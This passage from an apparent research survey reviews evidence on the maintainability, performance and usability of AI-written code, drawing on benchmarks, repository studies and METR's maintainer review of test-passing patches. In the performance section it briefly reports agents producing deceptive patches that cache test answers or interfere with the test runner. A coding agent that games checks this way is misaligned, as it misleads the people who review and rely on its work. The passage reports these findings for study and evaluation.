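The standard prompt contained only instructions to solve the problem and keep track of the packages used. Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts with instructions about quality. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as huge functions, heavy nesting and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt contained instructions to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then improve its structure.

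| Model | Prompt | Passed all tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
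| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts improved both measures for every model. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had lower average erosion than the human projects. These agents could evidently write code that scored much better than what they wrote under the standard prompt, so the missing instruction explains much of their poor performance on this part of maintainability.

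The code started cleaner but then mostly got worse, as before. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better scores than it started with. An instruction at each checkpoint apparently affects how the agent writes new code more than whether it reorganises old code. The anti-slop prompt may have discouraged reorganisation, since at later checkpoints it also told the agent to focus only on the new features.

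The improvement came with lower strict pass rates in five of the six comparisons, and the rate stayed level in the sixth. Security warnings had similarly led an agent to produce fewer working patches in SusVibes. GPT-5.5 dropped the most with the plan-first prompt, from 29 of the 196 checkpoints passed to 16. One early mistake can fail every later checkpoint of a problem, so a few problems could account for much of that drop. But the plan-first prompt slightly raised the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests, so correctness did not fall on every measure.

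The gains may also look larger than they are. The anti-slop prompt warns against huge functions, which is close to telling the agent what the erosion formula measures. An agent that splits a huge function to comply will lower its erosion score even if the pieces are no easier to change.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Real projects can be studied for longer, but under less controlled conditions. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file and matched the projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

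The study used a difference-in-differences design. Suppose complexity grows by 50% in projects that adopt Cursor and by 10% over the same period in projects that don't. The method treats the 10% as growth that would have happened anyway and attributes the rest to Cursor. This works only if complexity would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Cursor. The two groups followed similar paths before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but can't prove it.

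In the first month after adoption, projects added roughly three to five times as many lines as expected. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a static analyzer, a program that looks for faults in code without running it, rose by 30% on average. Total code complexity rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. Code duplication didn't change significantly.

Much of this increase came from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for each project's growth, Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings, but it still raised complexity by 9%. This is the better estimate of how much harder the code became to follow for its size. Maintainers still have to deal with the whole 42% increase, because all of it is in the project.

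In the study's statistical model, the logarithm of complexity also has a coefficient of −0.718 for the logarithm of lines added in the following month. Doubling the complexity therefore goes with about 39% fewer added lines (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61). The paper gives a decrease of 64.5%, which seems to come from inverting the ratio. The association supports Cunningham's idea of interest on technical debt, although a team that adds fewer lines may be doing better work.

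Too little complexity had accumulated to explain why the gain in speed vanished so quickly. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to rise by about three times its original level to cancel the gain. They think many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less, but they couldn't observe how much anyone used it. Projects in the comparison group may also have used other AI tools, and the tools have changed a great deal since the study.

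### Faults that stay in the code

For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues collected 302,600 commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that five AI assistants had written or helped to write in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analyzers on the code immediately before and after each commit, counted the new problems on the changed lines, and checked whether each problem remained in the project's latest version.

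About 9% of the AI commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are signs of poor structure or style such as unused variables and error handlers that catch everything. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). But they introduced more correctness and security errors than they fixed, with about 1.5 security problems introduced for each one fixed.

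Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present. The share was similar for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%), though fewer of the old ones should remain if developers removed problems at a steady rate. Perhaps developers remove most problems early and leave the rest alone. But the older problems come from different tools and projects than the newer ones, so the age groups aren't strictly comparable.

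The surviving problems vary in importance. In December 2024, one assistant wrote a web request without a time limit, which could make the program wait forever, and the request was still there when the researchers checked. An unused variable of the same age may never have wasted anyone's time, but the study counts the two equally. It also counts a problem as resolved when somebody deletes the whole file. The study didn't compare AI commits with human ones, so it can't show whether faults from AI assistants last longer than other faults.

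### Evidence that the code is no harder to change

Borg and colleagues came closest to measuring K directly. In late 2024 they recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, different participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

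The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developer had used AI. Any advantage to the second group from the original developer's use of AI was at most small and very uncertain. In the first phase, the median time was about 31% shorter with AI, and the resulting code was not detectably harder for the second group to change.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about the effort a change takes than any count of warnings, but the experiment covered only one kind of request, on code that had gone through one round of AI assistance. Human developers were in charge throughout, and the experiment largely predates autonomous coding agents. The lead author works for CodeScene, whose commercial quality measure the study used alongside completion time. SlopCodeBench found the largest problems after several rounds without a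 human, so the two results don't contradict each other.

For agents, the contrary evidence comes from how long merged code lasts. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. When each pull request (a proposed set of changes) was given the same weight regardless of its length, agents' lines were 17% less likely than human lines to be modified at any given time. When each line was given the same weight, the difference was no longer significant, so neither method showed that people had to rewrite agents' code sooner.

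Rahman and colleagues reanalysed these projects under 88 combinations of methods. For agents that work under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the result had the same direction in almost all of them. For Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous engineer, the result depended on the statistical method. When each line counted as independent evidence, people modified Devin's code sooner in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. That fell to 3 of 22 after allowing for lines in the same project tending to change together. Rahman and colleagues also discuss a study by Xia and Miller in which agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more bug fixes. In Rahman and colleagues' own data, the finding about bug fixes depended on how they classified the reasons for each change.

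All these lines had passed a maintainer's review, which probably removed some of the worst code. It is also unclear how survival relates to maintainability. A line may stay the same for a year because it is right, because nobody has asked for anything that affects it, or because the code around it is so confusing that nobody dares to touch it. To find out how hard agents' code is to change, researchers would have to time the changes, as Borg and colleagues did, on programs that agents had already extended several times.

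## Performance and usability: measurable, but only for given conditions of use

Unlike maintainability, performance and usability have accepted measures that a team can apply before release. But each result holds only for the load, hardware, people and tasks used in that measurement, and the team could always have chosen a stricter threshold.

### What a speed measurement covers

Latency is the time between a request and its response. It varies between requests, and an average doesn't show this variation, so engineers usually state latency in percentiles. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of requests finish.

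Suppose the online shop times 1,000 checkouts. Of these, 940 take 0.2 seconds, 50 take 1 second and 10 take 30 seconds. The average is 0.54 seconds, which no customer experienced. The median, or 50th percentile, is 0.2 seconds, and the 95th and 99th percentiles are both 1 second. The shop meets a target of "99% within 2 seconds", and would still meet it if the ten slowest checkouts had each taken an hour.

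The figures also depend on how busy the server is. In a simple model from queueing theory, requests arrive at random at a single server and need varying amounts of work. The average response time is then:

T = S / (1 − u)

Here S is the average time the server needs to process a request, and u is the share of the time it is busy. If S is 0.1 seconds, the average response takes 0.2 seconds when the server is busy half the time, 1 second at 90% and 10 seconds at 99%. Going from 50% to 90% means 80% more requests, but the average response takes five times as long, even though the code is the same.

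Performance can also depend heavily on settings outside the source code. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one unchanged version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, with different build and runtime settings. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the original program. Timings fluctuate even under fixed settings. Kadam cites a study in which running time varied by about 12% between runs, while the number of processor instructions varied by only 0.03%. However, instruction counts are a proxy for running time, and customers notice the wait.

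A performance requirement that states the load, hardware and settings comes close to having a true completion condition. A tester can check it on the delivered code, and a few thousand timed requests usually give a good estimate of the percentile. The same test should give much the same result next month. The result applies to the shop's customers only as long as their use resembles the test.

Teams often divide a target into a performance budget, which limits what each part may use. The shop could split its half second for showing a new total into 150 milliseconds for the database, 100 for the tax calculation, and so on. A programmer who wants to add a slow feature then has to save the time somewhere else. A budget can also limit the size of a page's images and scripts, which a build tool can check at every change. For websites, teams can use Google's ready-made limit, which counts loading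 as good if the main content appears within 2.5 seconds in at least 75% of visits.

### Error budgets

A test before release only predicts how a service will perform in use. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google's engineers manage performance after release. They choose an indicator, such as the share of requests that the service answers correctly within two seconds. They then set a service-level objective, which is a target for that indicator over a stated period. The error budget is the share that may fail, which is 100% minus the objective.

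An objective of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, since 30 days contain 43,200 minutes. A half-hour outage leaves 13.2 minutes for the rest of the period. If the team counts requests instead of minutes, a service that receives a million requests may fail on 1,000 of them.

While some of the error budget remains, developers can release new features and accept the risk that one causes an outage. Google's companion volume, *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), includes a sample policy for when the budget runs out. If a service has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, its developers stop releasing changes, except for urgent and security fixes, until the service meets its objective again.

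The team can therefore use the objective to decide what to work on next, but the work of meeting it never ends. The 30-day period moves forward each day, so a service that met its objective yesterday can miss it tomorrow. A developer also can't check the objective at delivery, because nobody has used the software for that long yet. An AI task that ends with a patch can include a load test, but somebody else has to meet the objective afterwards.

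The team could always set a stricter target, such as 99.99%, which cuts the allowance to 4.3 minutes. Google's engineers argue that 100% is almost never the right target, because a customer's phone and network fail far more often than a good service does, and the customer can't tell which one failed. They also suggest estimating what the next improvement is worth. If a service earns $1 million, going from 99.9% to 99.99% saves 0.09% of that, or $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less. This calculation gives the team a sensible reason to stop, though it leaves out customers who never come back after a bad outage.

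Google deliberately limits the reliability of Chubby, an internal service that coordinates programs, because other teams had begun to rely on it as if it never failed. If Chubby has had too few real failures in a quarter, its engineers switch it off for a while.

### Parts that meet their targets and fail together

A system can miss a performance target even when every part of it meets that target. Dean and Barroso (2013) explain why in *The Tail at Scale*. In their example, a server usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes more than a second for 1% of requests. A request that needs only one such server will rarely be slow. But a large search may need answers from 100 servers in parallel, and it can't finish until the slowest has answered.

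If slow responses occur independently, the probability that all 100 servers are fast is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The other 63% of searches take more than a second. To keep slow searches to 1%, each server could be slow only about once in 10,000 requests, instead of once in 100. Dean and Barroso calculate that with 2,000 servers, even that rate would make almost one search in five slow.

The assumption of independence matters. If a shared network fault, for example, slowed all the servers at the same moments, only 1% of searches would be slow. Real systems lie between these extremes. In a Google service that Dean and Barroso measured, the 99th percentile response time was 10 milliseconds for a single server and 140 milliseconds for all the servers a request needed.

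"The Tail at Scale" also describes ways to reduce delays by changing how servers work together, in addition to making each one faster. If a server hasn't answered promptly, a program can send a copy of the request to another server and use whichever answer comes first. In a test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending the copy after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds and added only 2% more requests. A developer who had finished each server to its own specification would have had no reason to build this, because it isn't part of any one server.

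### How fast is AI-written code?

Three benchmarks compare the speed of AI-written code with that of code written by human experts. To build *GSO* (Global Software Optimization), Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of 10 open-source projects for changes that had made the software much faster. They then asked an agent to speed up the version from before each change. The agent succeeds if its patch is correct and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup.

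*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) is similar but larger, with 498 tasks from nine Python projects. It scores each task by the speedup ratio, which is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made a calculation five times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 0.24.

In *EffiBench-X*, Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models write programs from scratch for 623 programming-contest problems in six languages, and compared them with the fastest accepted human solutions they had collected. The score is the human solution's running time divided by the model's, with a maximum of 1. Wrong solutions score zero, so the average mixes speed with correctness.

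| Benchmark | Tasks | Measure | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speedup | 41.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 (April 2026) |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Agent's speedup divided by the expert's, averaged | 0.225, Claude Opus 4.5 (April 2026) |
| EffiBench-X | 623 | Human's running time divided by the model's, averaged | About 62%, Qwen3-32B (2025) |

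The April figures come from the public rankings collected in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page has a higher score, 0.348 for MiniMax M3 in June 2026, but the model's developer reported it and nobody has verified it. All these scores predate the strongest current models, and Kadam found that more capable models tend to do better on GSO and SWE-fficiency.

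GSO shows the gap between correctness and speed most directly, because the speedup required to pass can be varied. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4 produced a correct patch for about 70% of tasks but reached 95% of the expert's speedup on fewer than 5%. The best score has since passed 40%, which suggests that the gap was partly due to the models' limited skill at the time.

Newer tests with other designs show the same gap. In Accelerate Bench, agents try to speed up 32 scientific programs, and the tasks are not based on any known human improvement. Sixteen agents, each with eight hours per program, made 512 attempts. Of these, 472 passed the correctness checks, but 126 of those produced programs less than 1.25 times as fast as the original. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks, yet it saved less running time on average than Kimi K3, which was correct on 28.

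In all the benchmarks that start from an existing program, the agent knows that speed is the goal. These benchmarks measure whether agents can optimise, but they can't show whether agents neglect speed when a request mentions only what the software should do.

*DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to that question by having models write new code. It adapts 1,000 data-science problems from questions on Stack Overflow and compares the running times of all the correct solutions from 16 models and a human. In the median task, the slowest correct solution took 14.5 times as long as the fastest. One example computes a running maximum within each group of a table. A programmer can use the library's built-in operation or have Python apply a function to each group in turn. Both give the same output, but the second takes roughly ten times as long.

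Their score places each solution on a logarithmic scale from the slowest correct solution to the fastest:

Score = (log t_max − log t) / (log t_max − log t_min)

Kimi K2.5 had the highest average speed score of the models, 73.6% on the tasks it solved, compared with 86.6% for the human reference. In a task with the median spread, these scores would correspond to taking about 2 and 1.4 times as long as the fastest solution. GPT-5.4 solved far more tasks than Kimi K2.5 (66.9% against 40.2%) but had a slightly lower speed score. Each model is scored only on the tasks it solved, so Kimi K2.5 may have had an easier set. The scale is also relative, so a new fastest solution to a task would lower the scores of all other solutions to it.

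### How the machine and the scoring rule change the result

Chen and colleagues tested whether the experts' patches would still qualify as improvements on other computers. They ran the patches from GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. Then they applied each benchmark's original rule for accepting tasks.

| Benchmark | Expert patches | Always faster than the old code | Always met the original rule |
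|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |

SWE-Perf did worst because its median patch changed the running time by only 0.03%, little enough for small fluctuations to turn a gain into a loss. GSO's patches mostly gave large gains, but its rule requires a speedup of about 1.2x in every selected test, and many patches fell short at least once in twelve runs. So an expert's improvement can meet a numerical threshold on one machine and miss it on another.

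The scoring rule matters just as much. Shetty and colleagues warn that an agent could exploit the geometric mean, a common way to average speedups. If a patch makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, the geometric mean of 0.1 and 1,000 is 10, which looks like a large overall speedup. The harmonic mean is about 0.2, so GSO uses the harmonic mean within each task.

SWE-fficiency uses the harmonic mean across tasks, where it has a different effect. With N tasks and speedup ratios SR, the score is:

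Score = N / Σ (1 / max(SR, 0.001))

Suppose an agent equals the expert on 497 of 498 tasks. On the last one, the expert made the program 1,000 times faster, and the agent's patch fails a test, which counts as no change. That task adds 1,000 to the sum, while the other 497 together add 497. The agent's score is therefore 498 / 1,497, or 0.33.

Real results show the same effect. For the eight agents that Chen and colleagues compared, the worst ten of the 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. Claude Opus 4.6 has a median speedup ratio of 1.006 and beat the expert on 258 tasks, but its official score of 0.155 seems to put it far behind human experts. The official score is more useful to an operator who can't tolerate a single very slow function. The median better describes a typical task, on which the agent matched the expert when somebody had asked for speed and pointed out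 the slow workload.

Some gains are also false. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which tested seven combinations of agent and model, concludes that raw speedup is unreliable because it can come from measurement errors, shortcuts that skip required work, or code tailored to the visible tests. GSO now has a second score that penalises deceptive patches, such as those that store a test's answers for reuse or interfere with the program that runs the tests.

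### Stopping at the first improvement

In the request reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, GSO's agents are instructed to make a test script faster, keep the software's behaviour the same, and rerun the script to confirm that performance has improved. The request sets no target for the improvement, and the 95% threshold is used only in the scoring. An agent that makes the script 10% faster has therefore followed the instructions, even if the expert's version was much faster.

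Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed in *PerfAgent* that agents tend to stop optimizing a program once a patch passes the tests and gives a noticeable speedup, but when fixing bugs, they kept checking long after the first correct fix. A passing test shows that the bug is gone, whereas a speedup doesn't show how much faster the program could be.

PerfAgent is a program that intercepts the agent's decision to stop:

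1. Before the agent starts, a profiler records where the program spends its time, and the agent receives a summary.
2. When the agent submits a patch, PerfAgent rebuilds the software and runs the tests that the patch affects.
3. If a test fails, the agent receives the error. Otherwise it receives the measured speedup and a new profile, with a request to continue.
4. After at most five submissions, PerfAgent keeps the fastest correct patch.

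With GPT-5.1, PerfAgent's patches matched the expert on 39.2% of GSO tasks, compared with 19.6% for OpenHands, a standard agent framework. On 100 tasks from SWE-fficiency, the figures were 74% and 26%. The average speedup of PerfAgent's GSO patches grew from 2.5x on the first submission to 6.4x on the fifth. On one GSO task, the fourth patch made a text-replacement function 5.87 times as fast as the original. The fifth patch was slightly slower, so PerfAgent returned the fourth.

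The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuing, because PerfAgent also supplies profiles and uses a different framework. On the SWE-fficiency tasks, most runs used up their $5 budget within one or two submissions, so better information probably accounts for much of that gain. The limit of five submissions is also arbitrary.

Measuring after every edit can mislead an agent about when to stop. In Accelerate Bench, one code change to QiboTN, a program for simulating quantum circuits, made the program only 1.01 times as fast on its own, but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. An agent that tried this change first would have had good reason to discard it.

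### Usable by whom, and for what

The conditions of use are part of the definition of usability in ISO 9241-11, the international standard on the subject, which refers to the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which specified users achieve specified goals in a specified context of use. Effectiveness covers accuracy and completeness; efficiency covers time, effort and other resources; and satisfaction depends on how far the experience meets the users' needs and expectations.

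The context of use includes the users' tasks, equipment and surroundings, so a product's usability varies from one context to another. The password reset may work well for office staff at their desks but badly for a 75-year-old customer who has to switch between an email and a web page on a small phone. If the shop tests only the staff, the result will be accurate for them but may not apply to that customer.

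The shop could require that at least 90% of customers over 65 reset their password on a phone within three minutes. This threshold is clear, but a small test can't verify it. If nine out of ten participants succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%, the shop would need 29 participants in a row to succeed. The choice of 90% is also open to question, and a 95% threshold would require 59 successes in a row.

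### How many users find the problems

Most usability tests have a more modest aim, which is to find problems that designers can fix. Suppose each user has a probability p of running into a particular problem. The chance that n users all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted a formula of this kind to several usability studies and found an average p of 0.31. With that value, five users find 84% of the problems. Nielsen turned this into a famous rule of thumb in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000). He argued that a team with the budget for 15 participants should run three tests with five each and fix the problems it finds after each test.

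If p is 0.05, however, five users find only 23% of the problems, and it takes 36 to find 84%. A problem that affects one customer in 20 is not negligible, since it would affect 5,000 customers of a shop that has 100,000.

Spool and Schroeder (2001) reported such a case in *Testing Web Sites: Five Users Is Nowhere Near Enough*. They watched 49 people shop on four commercial websites, and the first five users found only about 35% of the problems. If the formula holds, p was about 0.08. One likely reason is that shoppers looking for different products take different routes through a site and so encounter different problems. Nielsen's figure and theirs can both be right, because p depends on the product and the tasks.

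In *Beyond the Five-User Assumption*, Faulkner (2003) had 60 people use the same web-based timesheet and then drew many random groups from them. Groups of five found about 85% of the known problems on average, as Nielsen had predicted, but the worst group found only 55% and the best found nearly all of them. With ten users, the worst group found 80%, and with 20 it found 95%. A team that tests only one group can't tell whether that group found most of the problems.

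The formula also tends to overestimate the share of problems a test will find, because some problems are harder to find than others. Suppose half of them have a p of 0.6 and half have a p of 0.02. The average is still 0.31, for which the formula predicts that five users will find 84% of the problems. But they will find 99% of the first half and about 10% of the second, or 54% overall. A team also can't safely estimate p from its own small test. Every problem on its list affected at least one of the five participants, so none can have a measured rate below 20%, and the rarer problems that everyone missed aren't on the list.

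Nielsen's advice withstands most of this criticism if a team uses each test to improve the design, but not if the team uses it to decide when usability work is complete. Like an attempted attack on a system, a usability test can show that a problem exists, but five users having no trouble is only weak evidence against a problem that affects one person in 20.

### Interfaces that AI systems build

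There is little evidence about the usability of AI-generated interfaces. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 studies of qualities other than function. In its breakdown, security accounts for 33.6%, performance efficiency for 23.3% and maintainability for 17.2%. Usability has no category of its own, though 6% of the studies fall under "others". The search terms centred on code generation, so the review may have missed research on interface design.

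The available studies are mostly about accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use a page. That focus is understandable, since accessibility has published rules and programs can check some of them. In *Human or LLM?*, Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025) compared web code from GPT-4o and a Qwen model with code written by people. The models' code was often more accessible on basics such as colour contrast and text descriptions for images, but worse on the more complicated labels that tell screen-reading software what each part of a page does. So the models didn't neglect accessibility, at least where the rules were simple and common.

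In *CodeA11y*, Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) watched 16 developers without accessibility training build web pages with an AI assistant. The developers didn't ask the assistant for accessible code, didn't replace placeholder image descriptions with real ones, and couldn't tell whether the result complied. An automated check can confirm that an image has a description, but a placeholder would pass.

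Both studies involve older models, and neither measured whether visitors to the finished pages could do what they came for. ISO's definition requires that measurement. A coding agent can time its own program as often as its budget allows, but it can't observe a 75-year-old customer using a small phone unless somebody arranges the test.

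## What maintainers say about AI patches that pass the tests

The benchmarks described so far mostly measure one quality at a time, but the maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes go into it, have to judge a patch as a whole. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study comparing maintainers' judgements with the results of automated tests.

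### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR took its patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. An automated grader then checks the patch's functionality with two sets of tests. One set failed before the human fix and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass.

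METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 of the problems. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. It didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from, though it says they could sometimes have guessed from the style.

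The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

METR's main analysis counts every patch that failed the grader as rejected. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and found only one problem where the grader had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's 2026 finding that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions suggests the analysis may still slightly undercount the agents' valid patches.

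### Correcting for disagreement among reviewers

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had previously been merged. METR therefore divides every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 50%. The grader's figures need no correction because all the human patches pass it.

After this correction, maintainer acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR's counts for each model imply that about 56% of all patches passed the grader and that maintainers would accept about 21%, or 31% after the correction. Maintainers would therefore merge fewer than two in five of the passing patches before the correction, and a little over half after it. METR summarizes this by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly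 half of the passing patches.

Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of good patches if maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accept some bad patches, the corrected score is too high. If they recognised some of the human patches, which are already part of their projects, the 68% baseline is too high and the corrected score is too low. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Across that range, a raw rate of 34% would correct to anywhere between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

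### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. It warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

| Model | Patches that passed the grader | Task length, by grader | Task length, by maintainers | Reasons for rejection, as METR describes them |
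|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | Starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Many more accepted patches, but also more that failed in core function |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Hardly more accepted; many patches now failed only on code quality instead of failing the grader |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models |
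| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Mostly better code quality than Opus 4 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the functional grader almost equally often, so its results alone would not have shown that GPT-5's code was worse.

The maintainers could choose among three reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are functional failures that the tests missed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many rejections were for such failures rather than for style. The 24-point gap is therefore due to both weak tests and neglected qualities, and better tests would remove part of it.

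METR's categories don't cleanly separate functional from non-functional failures. METR recorded one main reason per patch, so a patch that failed functionally may also have been badly written. Security, performance and usability have no category of their own, and "code quality" mostly corresponds to maintainability. A maintainer could also have accepted a patch with a security flaw like those in SusVibes.

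### What "mergeable" means

The maintainers rejected about 15 human patches that the same projects had once accepted. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. So their disagreements with the earlier decisions were mostly about final details.

The verdict that a patch is mergeable therefore depends partly on who gives it and when, like a softgoal's label, so it can't be a true completion condition. The gap between the grader and the maintainers also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the study can't show whether their gaps reflect demanding projects or strict reviewers.

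METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it to be more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were again roughly half of what the grader gave them, so fussiness about details doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Limits of the study, and an earlier one on harder tasks

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every proposed change, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests. The study covers one benchmark and one agent framework, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a year old.

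The data also can't show whether newer models are closing the gap. Maintainer acceptance rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the difference went the other way.

An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used harder tasks. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects, which had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches and found none that a project could merge without changes.

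Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other code quality problems. One passed without implementing the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. Four patches are too few to give precise rates, and the reviewers weren't maintainers and knew the patches came from an AI. But since all four lacked adequate tests, and maintainers in the 2026 study were told to ignore missing tests, the gap that study found would probably have been wider under a project's normal rules.

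### What happens to patches that projects really merge

The maintainers in METR's study made hypothetical decisions. Two studies from September 2026 look at actual ones, though neither repeats METR's blind review with newer models. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that were meant to fix performance problems. Projects merged 41% of the agents' patches and 80% of the humans'. Of the 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the intended improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. Neither passing tests nor a maintainer's approval guarantees that a patch has the intended quality, especially if reading the code doesn't reveal that quality.

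*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of human merges needed one, about 15% of agent merges would. The agent that wrote the original pull request also supplied 69.6% of the fixes. At the time of merging, the pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest, so a reviewer would have had little basis for telling them apart.

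### Twice the output, with less human review

Counting merges and reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) costs a company far less than paying for careful reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts for a single mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Its lead author also led the Cursor study. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

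By April 2026, active developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that people weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers cautiously estimate that adopting AI tools accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, and they attribute the rest of the doubling to changes across the whole company.

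The measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. After merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

These figures are hard to compare with METR's, because the company changed how it reviewed code:

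| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

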